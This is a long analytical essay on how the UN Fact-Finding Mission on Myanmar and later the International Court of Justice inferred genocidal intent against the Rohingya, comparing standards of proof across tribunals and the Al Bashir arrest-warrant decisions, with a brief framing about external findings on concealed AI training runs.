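# How the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar Inferred Genocidal Intent, and Whether the Method Suits Findings about Concealed AI Development

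## Rakhine State in 2017 and the mission sent to investigate it

The UN Human Rights Council set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (the mission), a panel of three experts, in March 2017 to investigate alleged abuses by Myanmar's security forces. Myanmar never let the mission into the country, but in 2018 it concluded from interviews with survivors, satellite images and documents that the army's treatment of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country, allowed an inference of genocidal intent, meaning an intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (the Court), which decides disputes between states, held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the first time in its 80 years that the Court had held a state responsible for the crime, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s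 top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026).

### The Rohingya before 2017

Rakhine State borders Bangladesh and has a poverty rate nearly twice Myanmar's national average. Its two largest groups are the Rakhine, who are Buddhist and form the majority in the state, and the Rohingya, who formed the majority in the north until 2017. Myanmar's authorities reject the name Rohingya. They call the group "Bengali" and maintain that its members are illegal immigrants from Bangladesh.

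The law did not always treat the Rohingya as foreigners. The longer of the mission's two 2018 reports, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), describes this history. After independence, the Union Citizenship Act of 1948 gave citizenship to anyone born in the country to parents born there, if the family had made its permanent home there for at least two generations. Other long-term residents could apply. Belonging to an "indigenous race" was one route to citizenship but not a requirement, and most Muslims then living in what is now Rakhine State qualified. In a 1954 radio address, Prime Minister U Nu reportedly referred to the Rohingya by name and called them "our nationals, our brethren".

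The change began in the 1960s, when General Ne Win's dictatorship promoted the idea of "national races". Military governments later listed 135 such races, sorted into eight ethnic groups. Anyone not on the list counts as an outsider, however many generations their family has lived in Myanmar. The Rohingya are not on it. As officials tied citizenship ever more closely to the list, most Rohingya lost all proof of legal status and became stateless in practice. The government proposed to remedy this by verifying individual claims under a 1982 citizenship law. In its shorter report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), the mission argued that this could not work because the link between race and citizenship was itself the problem.

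Statelessness affected Rohingya from birth. In the 1990s the authorities in northern Rakhine stopped issuing birth certificates to Rohingya children. A child's only official record was then an entry on a household list, and without that entry a family could not get travel permits, permission to marry or a place in most government schools. A local order limited Rohingya families to two children. Officials put children born outside the rules on a separate "black list", which had 5,111 names according to one assessment in April 2013, though the real number was probably much higher. Rohingya could vote in the 2010 election but not in the 2015 election.

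Violence in 2012 made all of this worse, displacing more than 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya. Six years later the authorities still confined about 128,000 Rohingya and Kaman (another Muslim minority) to camps and similar sites. The mission found that the violence resulted from a plan to stir it up, and that the security forces were at least complicit. The government described it as fighting between communities, and the mission accepted that Rakhine and Rohingya groups had attacked each other. The mission later counted this whole history as part of its evidence of what the army intended in 2017.

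### The attacks and the clearance operations

The Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA) is an armed group that formed in response to the violence of 2012 and the growing restrictions. On 9 October 2016 its members attacked three border police posts in northern Rakhine, killed nine officers and took some weapons. The Tatmadaw, Myanmar's armed forces, led the response, which the authorities called "clearance operations". About 87,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. A government commission under the Vice-President then cleared the security forces of wrongdoing, but the mission found that the troops had used the same tactics as they would in 2017, on a smaller scale.

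Over the following months the security forces took down the fences around Rohingya houses and confiscated knives and other sharp tools. Officials pressed villagers to accept a "National Verification Card", which most refused because they thought it would permanently classify them as immigrants. In early August 2017, before ARSA's second attack, the Tatmadaw airlifted soldiers of its 33rd and 99th Light Infantry Divisions into the state. The mission took this build-up as a sign that the later operations were planned, though an army that expected another ARSA attack might also have sent reinforcements.

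In that attack, in the early hours of 25 August 2017, ARSA struck a military base and up to 30 security outposts across northern Rakhine and killed 12 members of the security forces. A few of its leaders had firearms and some fighters had improvised explosives, but most of the attackers were untrained villagers with sticks and knives.

The Tatmadaw responded within hours, and over the next weeks its operations reached hundreds of villages in Maungdaw, Buthidaung and Rathedaung townships. Witnesses from places far apart described similar attacks. Soldiers arrived early in the morning, often with police and sometimes with armed Rakhine men, fired into houses and at fleeing people, and set the buildings on fire. In the villages of Min Gyi and Maung Nu, they gathered the inhabitants, separated out the men and boys, and killed them. In Min Gyi they also took women and girls into houses, raped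 them, and burned the houses with the victims locked inside. The mission found that soldiers had committed gang rape on a large scale in at least ten village tracts.

Satellite images show partial or total destruction in at least 392 villages, 40 per cent of all settlements in northern Rakhine. Ethnic Rakhine settlements next to the burned ones were undamaged. About 80 per cent of the burning took place in the first three weeks, a good part of it after 5 September, the government's claimed end date for the operations. The death toll is only an estimate. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières put it at up to 10,000, which the mission considered conservative. According to WGCU, the Court gave about the same figure in 2026.

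By mid-August 2018 nearly 725,000 Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh. Other totals range from "more than 720,000" in Human Rights Watch's *Justice for International Crimes in Myanmar* to more than 740,000 in Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*. The difference does not affect the legal argument.

ARSA committed abuses too. According to the mission, ARSA members killed dozens of suspected informants and burned a Rakhine village on 25 August. The mission also confirmed that Hindu men and women from Kha Maung Seik were killed, allegedly up to 100 of them, but could not establish who killed them. Myanmar has maintained that its forces were conducting legitimate operations against ARSA.

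### The mission and its reports

The Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body for human rights, created the mission by resolution 34/22 on 24 March 2017, five months before the operations that became its main subject. The Council's President appointed Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia as chair, with Radhika Coomaraswamy of Sri Lanka and Christopher Sidoti of Australia as members. A small staff supported them, including a military adviser and a specialist in sexual violence.

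The resolution required the mission to establish the facts of alleged violations by the security forces, and of abuses more generally, "with a view to ensuring full accountability for perpetrators and justice for victims". The members read this broadly and examined events going back to 2011, in Kachin and Shan States in the north of Myanmar as well as Rakhine, and by armed groups as well as the state. They also inferred from the reference to accountability that they should try to identify perpetrators. If they had only catalogued violations, they could have described what the army did without examining what its commanders intended.

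Myanmar did not cooperate with the mission at any stage. The mission requested entry in letters of 4 September 2017, 17 November 2017 and 29 January 2018, and sent a detailed list of questions on 27 March 2018. It had some informal contact with officials but received no official reply. Before publication, it gave the government its draft findings to comment on or correct, and in February 2019 it requested entry again. The government responded to neither. The mission therefore worked from outside the country, relying mainly on 875 in-depth interviews with victims and eyewitnesses.

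The mission's conclusions on genocide are spread over several documents, which lawyers usually cite by their UN symbols. The main report, A/HRC/39/64, is about 20 pages long, and the mission released it on 27 August 2018. The full factual and legal analysis, including most of the reasoning about intent, is in A/HRC/39/CRP.2, a document of more than 400 pages from September 2018. The mission's final report, A/HRC/42/50, is from August 2019. The UN Human Rights Council's *Detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2019), or A/HRC/42/CRP.5, supports it. The mission also published separate papers in 2019 on the Tatmadaw's business interests and on sexual violence.

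### What the mission concluded about genocide

The mission found that the law of genocide protects the Rohingya as a group, and that the security forces had committed four of the five acts that can amount to the crime: killing, causing serious harm, imposing destructive conditions of life and imposing measures to prevent births. To assess intent, it compared its evidence with cases in which international tribunals had found genocide. It limited its conclusion to saying, in its 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, that there was "sufficient information to warrant the investigation and prosecution of senior officials" in the Tatmadaw's command, "so that a competent court can determine their liability for genocide".

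The mission did not find any named person guilty of genocide, and it explained why in its detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council. Genocide depends on what a particular perpetrator, or group of perpetrators, intended at the relevant time, so nobody can find that it occurred "in the abstract". The mission had neither the mandate nor the information to determine what individuals had intended. It could, however, examine whether the facts from which tribunals had inferred genocidal intent elsewhere were also present in Rakhine State, and leave the answer for a later court to use.

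Unlike a criminal court, which hears the accused and convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, the mission heard no defence from the Tatmadaw and worked to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which it acknowledged was lower. It could not punish anyone or bind any state. Its findings were probably closest to a domestic prosecutor's decision that there is a case to answer. The mission did publish six names as priorities for investigation, beginning with the Commander-in-Chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing.

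The mission still took a view on the intent behind the operations. It wrote that it had considered other possible explanations and that these "can be discounted as unreasonable". But it declined to attribute that intent to any one officer, which is slightly awkward because the mission itself argued that genocidal intent must always belong to someone.

The mission's public statements soon became less careful. When Darusman took the report to the UN Security Council, he told a press conference that "it is an ongoing genocide", according to *'Ongoing genocide' underway against Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims*. The mission's written language also became stronger. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2019) affirmed that Myanmar as a state bore responsibility under the prohibition of genocide, and that further investigation had strengthened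 the inference of intent. In the executive summary of its detailed findings that year, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar listed the government's "prior commission of genocide" among its reasons for fearing more of it. People who write that "the UN found genocide in 2018" are usually conflating these statements with the mission's narrower formal conclusion that year, which was that there was a case for a court to decide.

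Governments disagreed over the report from the start. When the Council debated it that September, some speakers agreed that the evidence warranted investigating senior officers for genocide, while others objected that the mission had relied on a single type of source (UN Geneva, 2018).

### From the report to the judgment

The main dates after the 2018 report are these, with those of the court case taken from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *ICJ* page:

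- **September 2018:** The Human Rights Council extended the mission until a successor could start work. This was the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (the Mechanism), which took over the mission's material and builds case files for courts.
- **11 November 2019:** The Gambia, on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, filed an application against Myanmar at the Court under the Genocide Convention.
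- **23 January 2020:** The Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts and to preserve evidence while the case continued.
- **2022:** The Court rejected Myanmar's objections to its jurisdiction.
- **12 to 29 January 2026:** The Court held hearings on the merits and heard four witnesses and one expert.
- **19 November 2026:** The Court held Myanmar responsible for genocide. The ruling concerns the state and not the criminal guilt of individual commanders, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explains, so the prosecutions that the mission called for in 2018 remain a matter for other courts. A day later a government spokeswoman called the decision "not fair" because not all the judges had agreed, according to Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling ‘Unfair’*.

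An outside body might also have to reach a finding without entry or cooperation if it suspected a state or company of hiding an AI training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or the capabilities of one of its AI systems. The later sections are about whether the mission's reasoning could support such a finding, or whether it depends on kinds of evidence left by mass violence but not by secret computing.

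## What genocidal intent is and how it can be proved

Article II of the 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly moving the group's children to another group. Any of these is genocide if the perpetrator acts "with intent to destroy" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, "in whole or in part". The words "as such" in the definition mean that the perpetrator must target the victims because they belong to the group.

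The Genocide Convention's list of protected groups does not include political groups. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word genocide in 1944, had a broader crime in mind. According to Philippe Sands, one of The Gambia's lawyers, he accepted a narrower one in order to get a treaty at all (quoted in Hindustan Times, *From a word coined in 1944 to ICJ's Rohingya ruling*). In another respect, the crime is wider than most people assume. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that the definition requires nothing on the scale of the Holocaust, which is what people usually picture, and in principle no killing at all.

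### Killing, motive, persecution and expulsion

Suppose that soldiers enter a minority village, take forty men out of their houses and shoot them. Each of the five acts has its own mental element, and for killing it is the intent to kill, which these soldiers have. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court treats this element as met whether the perpetrator wants the death or knows that it is a likely result. That is enough for forty murders, but for genocide the commander must also intend the killings to help destroy the group or part of it.

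Why he wants that is a separate matter. A commander who wipes out a community for its land still intends to destroy it, just as an heir who poisons his aunt for her money intends her death. The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the UN criminal court for the wars of the 1990s, said in the case of Goran Jelisić in 2001 that a personal motive such as profit or power does not exclude genocidal intent. A military aim does not necessarily exclude it either. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), credits the Court with making clear that a perpetrator can have several compatible intentions, one of them genocidal.

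The commander might instead have picked the men because of their ethnicity, to punish the minority for a rebel attack or to keep it subordinate. That is persecution, a crime against humanity. He discriminates against the group and kills some of its members, but he expects the group to survive, though more frightened. In the *Kupreškić* case in 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal described genocide as an extreme form of persecution. This is sensible, but it does not specify where persecution becomes genocide.

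Or he might shoot forty men so that the other two thousand villagers run for the border. His intent is then to expel them, which people commonly call "ethnic cleansing". The Court held in 2007 that neither a policy of making an area ethnically homogeneous nor the forced displacement that carries it out is in itself genocide, although expulsion can be evidence of the perpetrators' other aims. If the commander's intent were genocidal, he would shoot the forty because he wanted the community to stop existing, and he would kill the other two thousand too if he could.

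The forty bodies look the same in every version, so a court has to look at the surrounding facts, such as whether the soldiers left a road open, whether they fired on people who used it, and whether they spared children who could not have been rebels. Even then, more than one version may be true, because a commander may want to kill as many people as he can and drive out the rest. According to Hindustan Times, the Court accepted in 2026 that an intent to displace and an intent to destroy can exist together.

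Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the Court's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they doubt that this will strengthen the Convention. The distinction has probably become harder to draw. But the same conduct can fall under more than one of these categories, and a court that insisted on a single aim would have to clear anyone who meant both to destroy a group and to drive it out.

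### How large a part of the group

The leading decision on "in part" is the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2004 appeal judgment against Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a Muslim enclave in eastern Bosnia that the UN had declared a safe area. The army sent the women, young children and many of the elderly away on buses and killed between 7,000 and 8,000 men and boys. Krstić's lawyers argued that the Muslims of Srebrenica were too small a part of the Bosnian Muslims to count.

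The appeals judges held that the part must be "substantial", meaning significant enough that destroying it would affect the group as a whole. They started with its size, both in absolute numbers and relative to the whole group. A court can also consider whether the part is prominent within the group, whether the rest of the group depends on it to survive, and how far the perpetrators' control extended. The roughly 40,000 Muslims in the Srebrenica enclave were less than 3 per cent of all Bosnian Muslims. The judges still considered them a substantial part, because the town stood in the way of a continuous Serb territory and its fall showed all other Bosnian Muslims that they could not rely on UN protection.

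"In part" therefore describes how much of the group the perpetrator aims to destroy, and it sets no minimum number of dead. Aceris Law reports that in 2026 the Court found that the roughly 815,000 Rohingya of northern Rakhine State were a substantial part of the Rohingya by their number alone. The estimate of at least 10,000 deaths is a little over one per cent of those 815,000. That figure does not settle whether genocide occurred, but it is relevant to what the army was trying to do.

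The *Krstić* judgment also bears on whether intent means purpose or only knowledge. Martin identifies this as one of three questions tangled together in the debate about genocide, along with how certain a court must be and which inferences it may draw. The judges found that Krstić knew some of his superiors intended genocide and that he let them use his troops, but they were not satisfied that he shared the intention. They replaced his conviction as a perpetrator with one for aiding and abetting genocide and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35. Knowing that a group will probably perish is therefore not enough to make someone a perpetrator, at least in that tribunal's case law.

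### The meaning of "destroy"

The Convention requires an intent to "destroy" a group but does not define the word. On the narrow reading, the perpetrator must want the group to end physically or biologically, through its members dying or becoming unable to have children. On the broad reading, it is enough to want the group to end as a social unit, for example by breaking up its families and scattering its members so widely that no community remains.

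The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges adopted the narrow reading in *Krstić* in 2001, but accepted that attacks on mosques or houses can be evidence of an intent to destroy people. The Court followed in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) and *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015). Supporters of the narrow reading rely mainly on the drafting history. The states that negotiated the treaty considered including cultural genocide and voted to leave it out.

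Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal "Intent to Destroy"*, argued before the judgment that the Court should reconsider its reading of "destroy". The word "physically" does not appear next to "destroy" in the opening words of Article II. Under the general law of treaties, a court starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and uses drafting history as a secondary aid. In her account, the tribunal and the Court went to the drafting history without mentioning the primary rules. She also thinks the Court copied the criminal tribunals without asking whether Article II should be read the same way when it is a treaty obligation between states.

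That last criticism is fair. A criminal court has good reason to read an unclear offence narrowly, because the accused should get the benefit of the doubt about what the law forbids. That reason is weaker when the defendant is a state that agreed to the treaty.

Deen-Racsmány could also point to judges who had taken a broader view, such as Judge Shahabuddeen in his partial dissent in the *Krstić* appeal. Even Serbia's lawyer had conceded in the Croatian case that reasonable people could once differ on the point, though he thought the case law had since settled it. The Genocide Convention's text also offers some support for the broad reading, because it lists forcibly transferring children to another group as an act of genocide, even though the transfer kills none of them. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that such transfers end the group biologically a generation later.

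The dispute mattered for the Rohingya because the mission had found in 2018 that soldiers committed sexual violence partly to weaken the community's social cohesion and break down its way of life. If that counts as destruction, genocidal intent becomes easier to prove. In 2019 Myanmar stressed the distinction between physical and cultural genocide, citing a passage in the mission's own report. By the January 2026 hearings, however, both sides accepted the Court's narrow reading.

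The Court kept the formula but interpreted it more broadly. According to Hindustan Times, it held that "destroy" refers to "physical or biological destruction of the group" and not to destruction of its culture. Yet Aceris Law reports that the Court did not limit the destruction of a group to the death, biological destruction or physical injury of its individual members. The Court said that serious mental harm and the forcible transfer of children, for example, can end a group while its members live. The two statements are consistent if "destruction" refers to the group rather than to each member. The group must come to an end through one or more of the acts in Article II, so destroying cultural heritage alone is not enough, but its members need not die.

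This gives Deen-Racsmány part of what she wanted, but leaves open the hard case of a perpetrator who rapes and terrorises a community so that the survivors will scatter and never live together again. In EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic reads most of what the Court wrote about the definition as restating orthodox positions, though he sees some "interpretative loosening" on intent.

### Whose intention is a state's intention

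This is easiest to apply to a person. A state has no mind, so when a court finds that a state intended something, it must be referring to the intentions of people who act for the state, and it has to decide whose intentions count.

In 2007 the Court held that the Convention forbids states themselves to commit genocide. It rejected Serbia's argument that the Convention only obliges states to prevent genocide and to punish individuals for it. A state is responsible if its army, another of its organs, or anyone else whose conduct the law attributes to it commits one of the listed acts with the required intent. The Court can find a state responsible even if no criminal court has convicted anyone.

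The clearest way to show the intent is through a plan or policy adopted at the top, but usable plans are rare. Hindustan Times quotes Sands as saying that since Nazi Germany, leaders who want to destroy groups have learned not to write it down. Documents that do exist tend to be ambiguous. Bosnia relied on six "strategic goals" that the Bosnian Serb leadership had announced in May 1992, the first of which was separation from the country's other two national communities. The Court replied that the leadership could have achieved separation by moving people. In its counter-claim against Croatia, Serbia relied on the minutes of a 1995 meeting where President Franjo Tuđman spoke of striking the Serbs so hard that they would practically disappear. The Court read the discussion as showing, at most, that Croatia's leaders wanted most of the Serbs to leave.

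The other way is to infer the intent from a pattern of conduct. If many units in many places do similar things that make sense only as steps towards destroying a group, a court can conclude that whoever directed them had that aim, even if it cannot identify who decided on it. Coordinated operations might show that an army was trying to wipe out a minority, but the fact that ten of its soldiers each wanted to would not.

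It is still not obvious whose state of mind such a finding describes. According to Deen-Racsmány, Myanmar argued at the 2026 hearings that the Court should not automatically judge states by the criteria that criminal tribunals had developed for individuals. Milanovic reports in EJIL: Talk! that the judges' disagreement in the case was partly about what genocidal intent is when the accused is a state.

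### How the criminal tribunals inferred intent

Courts have considerable experience of inferring genocidal intent in criminal trials. According to The Straits Times' *How is genocide proven in court?*, UN tribunals convicted dozens of people of genocide in Rwanda and Bosnia. Statements or orders revealed the intent directly in some of those cases, but in others the judges had to infer it.

The Rwanda tribunal set out the basic approach in 1998, when it convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of Taba, of genocide. It was the first such conviction by an international court. The tribunal held that judges could infer genocidal intent from other crimes committed systematically against the same group, including crimes by other people, from the scale and general nature of the atrocities, and from whether the perpetrators deliberately chose members of one group while leaving others alone. In Rwanda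 this selection was often unmistakable, because militiamen at roadblocks checked identity cards that stated the holder's ethnicity and killed the Tutsi.

A year later, in *Kayishema and Ruzindana*, the tribunal added the use of derogatory language, the weapons used and the injuries they caused, attacks on the group's property, and methodical planning. The Yugoslavia tribunal also counted acts that strike at the foundations of a group as evidence of intent. Its appeals chamber held in *Jelisić* that a plan is not a legal element of genocide, though it can be strong evidence of intent.

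These factors differ in how well they distinguish genocidal intent from an intent to persecute or expel. Selective killing shows that the violence was not random, but someone who wants to persecute or expel a group will also select its members. Hate speech has the same limitation. Scale is stronger evidence, because terrorising a population usually takes fewer deaths than destroying it. Attacks on children or on people already fleeing are even harder to explain as punishment or expulsion. This is one reason the tribunals assessed the factors together.

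In *Krstić*, for example, the defence argued that the army had killed the men of Srebrenica because they were potential soldiers. The judges answered that the victims included boys, old men and severely disabled men. The defence also had strong evidence in its favour: the army had bused the women and children to safety, which an army that wants to destroy a community does not normally do. The judges thought that the army might have feared an international outcry, and that killing the men while removing everyone else made it very unlikely that the Muslims of Srebrenica could ever re-establish themselves. This reasoning is plausible, but the judges were also explaining away a fact that pointed against their conclusion.

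The International Court of Justice's main headings on intent in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) are very close to the tribunals' list. They cover the general context and other culpable acts, selective targeting, acts that violate the foundations of the group, and the systematic nature and scale of the conduct. The mission had used a similar list in 2018.

### Bosnia v. Serbia and Croatia v. Serbia

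The Court's own test comes from its two earlier genocide cases. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (para. 373), it required proof of specific intent from the particular circumstances, unless the applicant could convincingly demonstrate a general plan. To count as evidence of that intent, a pattern of conduct had to be one that "could only point to" such intent.

Bosnia had argued that the repetition of atrocities, in one community after another over several years, showed an intent to destroy the Bosnian Muslims. The Court accepted that there had been massive killings across the country and terrible abuse in detention camps, but it found an intent to destroy only at Srebrenica, where it relied heavily on the Yugoslavia tribunal's convictions. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the Court could not attribute even that massacre to Serbia, because the perpetrators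 belonged to the Bosnian Serb army. The Court did hold Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and for failing to cooperate with the tribunal in punishing it.

In the second case, Croatia objected that the wording of paragraph 373 was too strict, since someone can always think up another explanation. The Court answered at paragraph 148 of its 2015 judgment that the wording had always implied a requirement of reasonableness. Under this "only reasonable inference" test, genocidal intent can be inferred from a pattern of conduct if and only if it is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn".

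Croatia still failed to prove genocidal intent. The Court found that Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed Croats in the regions they attacked, and that the attacks followed a pattern, but it concluded that the aim was to make the Croats leave. Serb forces had organised expulsions, and they had often held large numbers of Croats in their power without killing them. The Court also considered the number of deaths Croatia alleged, about 12,500, small compared with the Croat population of those regions, which was about 1.7 million or more. Serbia's counter-claim over Croatia's 1995 offensive against the Krajina Serbs also failed on intent.

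Under one per cent of the population was killed in Croatia's case and a little over one per cent in northern Rakhine, so the death toll alone cannot explain why the two cases ended differently. According to Hindustan Times, the Court explained in 2026 that the evidence in both Balkan cases had shown a deliberate practice of moving people out, and that it found no such plan in Myanmar.

The Court regards the "only reasonable inference" test, which is not in the Convention, as a general rule of international criminal law. Adnan argued in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*, written before the judgment, that the test favours the accused state because some alternative account, such as counter-terrorism, loss of control or mixed motives, is almost always available. Much depends on how well an alternative must fit the evidence before judges call it reasonable. Expulsion fitted the Croatian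 evidence quite well, including the buses. If it had explained the burned villages but not the treatment of people who were already leaving, the Court would have had to decide how much evidence a reasonable explanation can leave unexplained, and paragraph 148 contains no rule for that.

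## What "reasonable grounds" requires when the finding is about an intention

The mission wrote its standard of proof with events in mind. In its 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council, it applied "reasonable grounds" to its "factual findings". The evidence met this standard if there was enough reliable first-hand material, consistent with what else was known, for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that an event or pattern of events had taken place. For example, if two villagers give separate, credible accounts of soldiers setting fire to their village, and a satellite image shows the burnt houses, a prudent person can conclude that soldiers burned it. The investigators do not have to exclude every other possible cause.

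To meet the "reasonable grounds" standard, the information has to be good enough and the conclusion has to be one that a sensible person could draw from it. The mission's detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council set out rules for corroborating information. An individual incident needed one credible first-hand source and at least one other credible source to confirm it independently. Victims of torture or sexual violence often had no second witness. In those cases the mission accepted a single credible account if it fitted what was known of the incident or of similar ones nearby, and what the interviewer could observe, such as scars. These rules are hard to apply to an intention, because nobody can see one and the people a commander tells about his plans are seldom available for interview.

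### Where the standard ranks

Lawyers rank standards of proof by how convinced the decision-maker has to be. Reasonable suspicion, which is enough to justify an arrest, is near the bottom and means only that the person may have committed the offence. Reasonable grounds is usually placed at the same level or slightly higher. The balance of probabilities, the normal standard in civil cases in common-law countries, is the next level up and requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require for a conviction, is at the top.

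In genocide cases, the International Court of Justice must be "fully convinced" by evidence that is "fully conclusive". Most lawyers would place this close to the criminal standard, though the Court has not equated the two. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* explains that the Court is fully convinced of genocidal intent if, and only if, that intent is the "only reasonable inference" from all the evidence taken together, which is the test from its earlier cases.

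None of these standards has an agreed percentage. The balance of probabilities comes closest, because "more likely than not" naturally means more than 50 per cent. People who put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt often choose 90 or 95 per cent, but courts generally refuse to give one. For reasonable grounds, it is unclear whether the number would be above or below 50 per cent.

### Facts, and what they show about purpose

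To make a finding about intent, investigators first establish what the soldiers did and then infer why. They can be almost certain about the acts and still quite unsure about the intent behind them.

A fact-finding body therefore has to choose a test for inferring intent, which it does not have to do when finding that a village was burned. The same interviews and photographs could pass one test and fail another. The body could establish the facts on reasonable grounds and then require that genocidal intent be the only reasonable explanation for them. It could be as lenient about the inference as about the facts, and accept genocidal intent if it is one reasonable explanation among several. Or it could ask whether the evidence as a whole gives reasonable grounds to believe that the intent existed.

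Doubts about the facts also make the inference less certain. Suppose an inference works only if three things are true: soldiers killed small children, they fired on people who were running away, and they did both under orders. If each is 80 per cent likely and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. An inference from a pattern is less fragile because it can hold even if some of the reports are wrong. If investigators have reports of massacres in ten villages, each 80 per cent likely to be accurate, the chance that at least six are accurate is about 97 per cent. That figure also assumes that errors in the reports are independent, which they may not be, since refugees who have lived in the same camp for months may have heard each other's stories.

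### Which combination the mission used

The mission never stated its approach to intent in one place, so readers have to piece it together from several paragraphs of its detailed findings for the UN Human Rights Council. The opening chapter applies "reasonable grounds" to "individual cases, incidents and patterns of conduct" and does not mention intentions. The chapter on crimes gives the phrase another meaning. There, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had committed an international crime meant that a prosecutor would have enough to proceed with an investigation and prepare a case (para. 1386). This is a claim about what should happen next, and is weaker than saying that the crime probably took place.

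The mission also cited the "only reasonable inference" test, but as the rule for establishing intent beyond reasonable doubt (para. 1415). The mission itself applied an easier test, asking whether Rakhine State resembled cases where tribunals had drawn a "reasonable inference" of genocidal intent. It therefore described individual factors cautiously, writing that official tolerance of hate speech "could constitute" an indicator and that the soldiers' own words "may demonstrate" an intent to destroy.

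The mission then did more than this question required. It asked whether the evidence could support any other reasonable inference, went through the possible purposes, and found it "difficult to consider any such inferences as reasonable". Yet in its final sentence on the subject it returned to the easier question, concluding "on reasonable grounds, that the factors allowing the inference of genocidal intent are present" (para. 1441).

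The mission found its facts on reasonable grounds and tested the inference of genocidal intent by something very close to the "only reasonable inference" test, but its stated conclusion did not depend on passing that test. It was this cautious only about genocide. In the same document, it concluded on reasonable grounds that the Commander-in-Chief and other senior officers were criminally liable for their troops' crimes, which requires that they knew or should have known of them. The mission was therefore willing to make findings about commanders' knowledge, but not about which of them wanted to destroy the Rohingya.

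When it spoke publicly at the Human Rights Council in September 2018, the mission used stronger wording, saying that the circumstances were such as to "warrant" an inference of genocidal intent (UN Geneva). A reasonable person could refuse an inference that the evidence only allows, but "warrant" suggests that they should draw it. According to the human rights organisation ACHRS (2026), the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan went further still, concluding that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference" from the conduct of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force, in and around the city of El Fasher. A fact-finding body can evidently adopt the strict test openly, so the Myanmar mission chose its milder wording.

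### The Al Bashir decisions

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, had already faced this problem in the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. Its prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, asked for a warrant to arrest al-Bashir over the war in Darfur. The application alleged three counts of genocide against the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. A later ICC decision lists the counts as killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and inflicting conditions of life meant to destroy the groups.

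Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, the standard of proof rises as a case advances. Judges issue an arrest warrant if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed the crime. They send the case to trial on "substantial grounds", and convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Judges Akua Kuenyehia, Anita Ušacka and Sylvia Steiner ruled on the application on 4 March 2009, in the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution's Application for a Warrant of Arrest* (2009). They issued a warrant for crimes against humanity and war crimes, the ICC's first against a sitting head of state, but refused to include genocide, with Ušacka dissenting. The majority held that there were no reasonable grounds to believe in an intent to destroy these groups, because such an intent was "not the only reasonable conclusion to be drawn" from the prosecution's material.

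The prosecution appealed. In its brief to the ICC that July, it argued that all three judges had accepted genocidal intent as a reasonable inference, Ušacka openly and the majority by implication. It also argued that the majority, by requiring genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference, had applied the standard for a conviction to a decision about an arrest.

On 3 February 2010 the Appeals Chamber of the ICC (2010) unanimously agreed. It reversed the refusal because of "an erroneous standard of proof" and told the lower chamber to decide again. The judges reasoned that a prosecutor who must show that genocidal intent is the only reasonable conclusion has to disprove every other reasonable conclusion, and so has to eliminate reasonable doubt, which is required only at trial. They compared this with European human rights law, which allows an arrest on a reasonable suspicion that the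 person may have committed an offence. Salon's *Genocide charge possible for Sudan's al-Bashir* (2010) quotes their view that the lower chamber's standard "was higher and more demanding than what is required".

The appeals judges did not decide that al-Bashir had genocidal intent. They also declined Moreno Ocampo's request to order a genocide warrant themselves, according to JURIST's *ICC orders trial chamber to reconsider al-Bashir genocide charges* (2010). The lower chamber issued one on 12 July 2010, bringing the ICC's first genocide charges (Coalition for the ICC's *Omar al-Bashir*). The main change since that chamber's earlier refusal was the test it had to apply.

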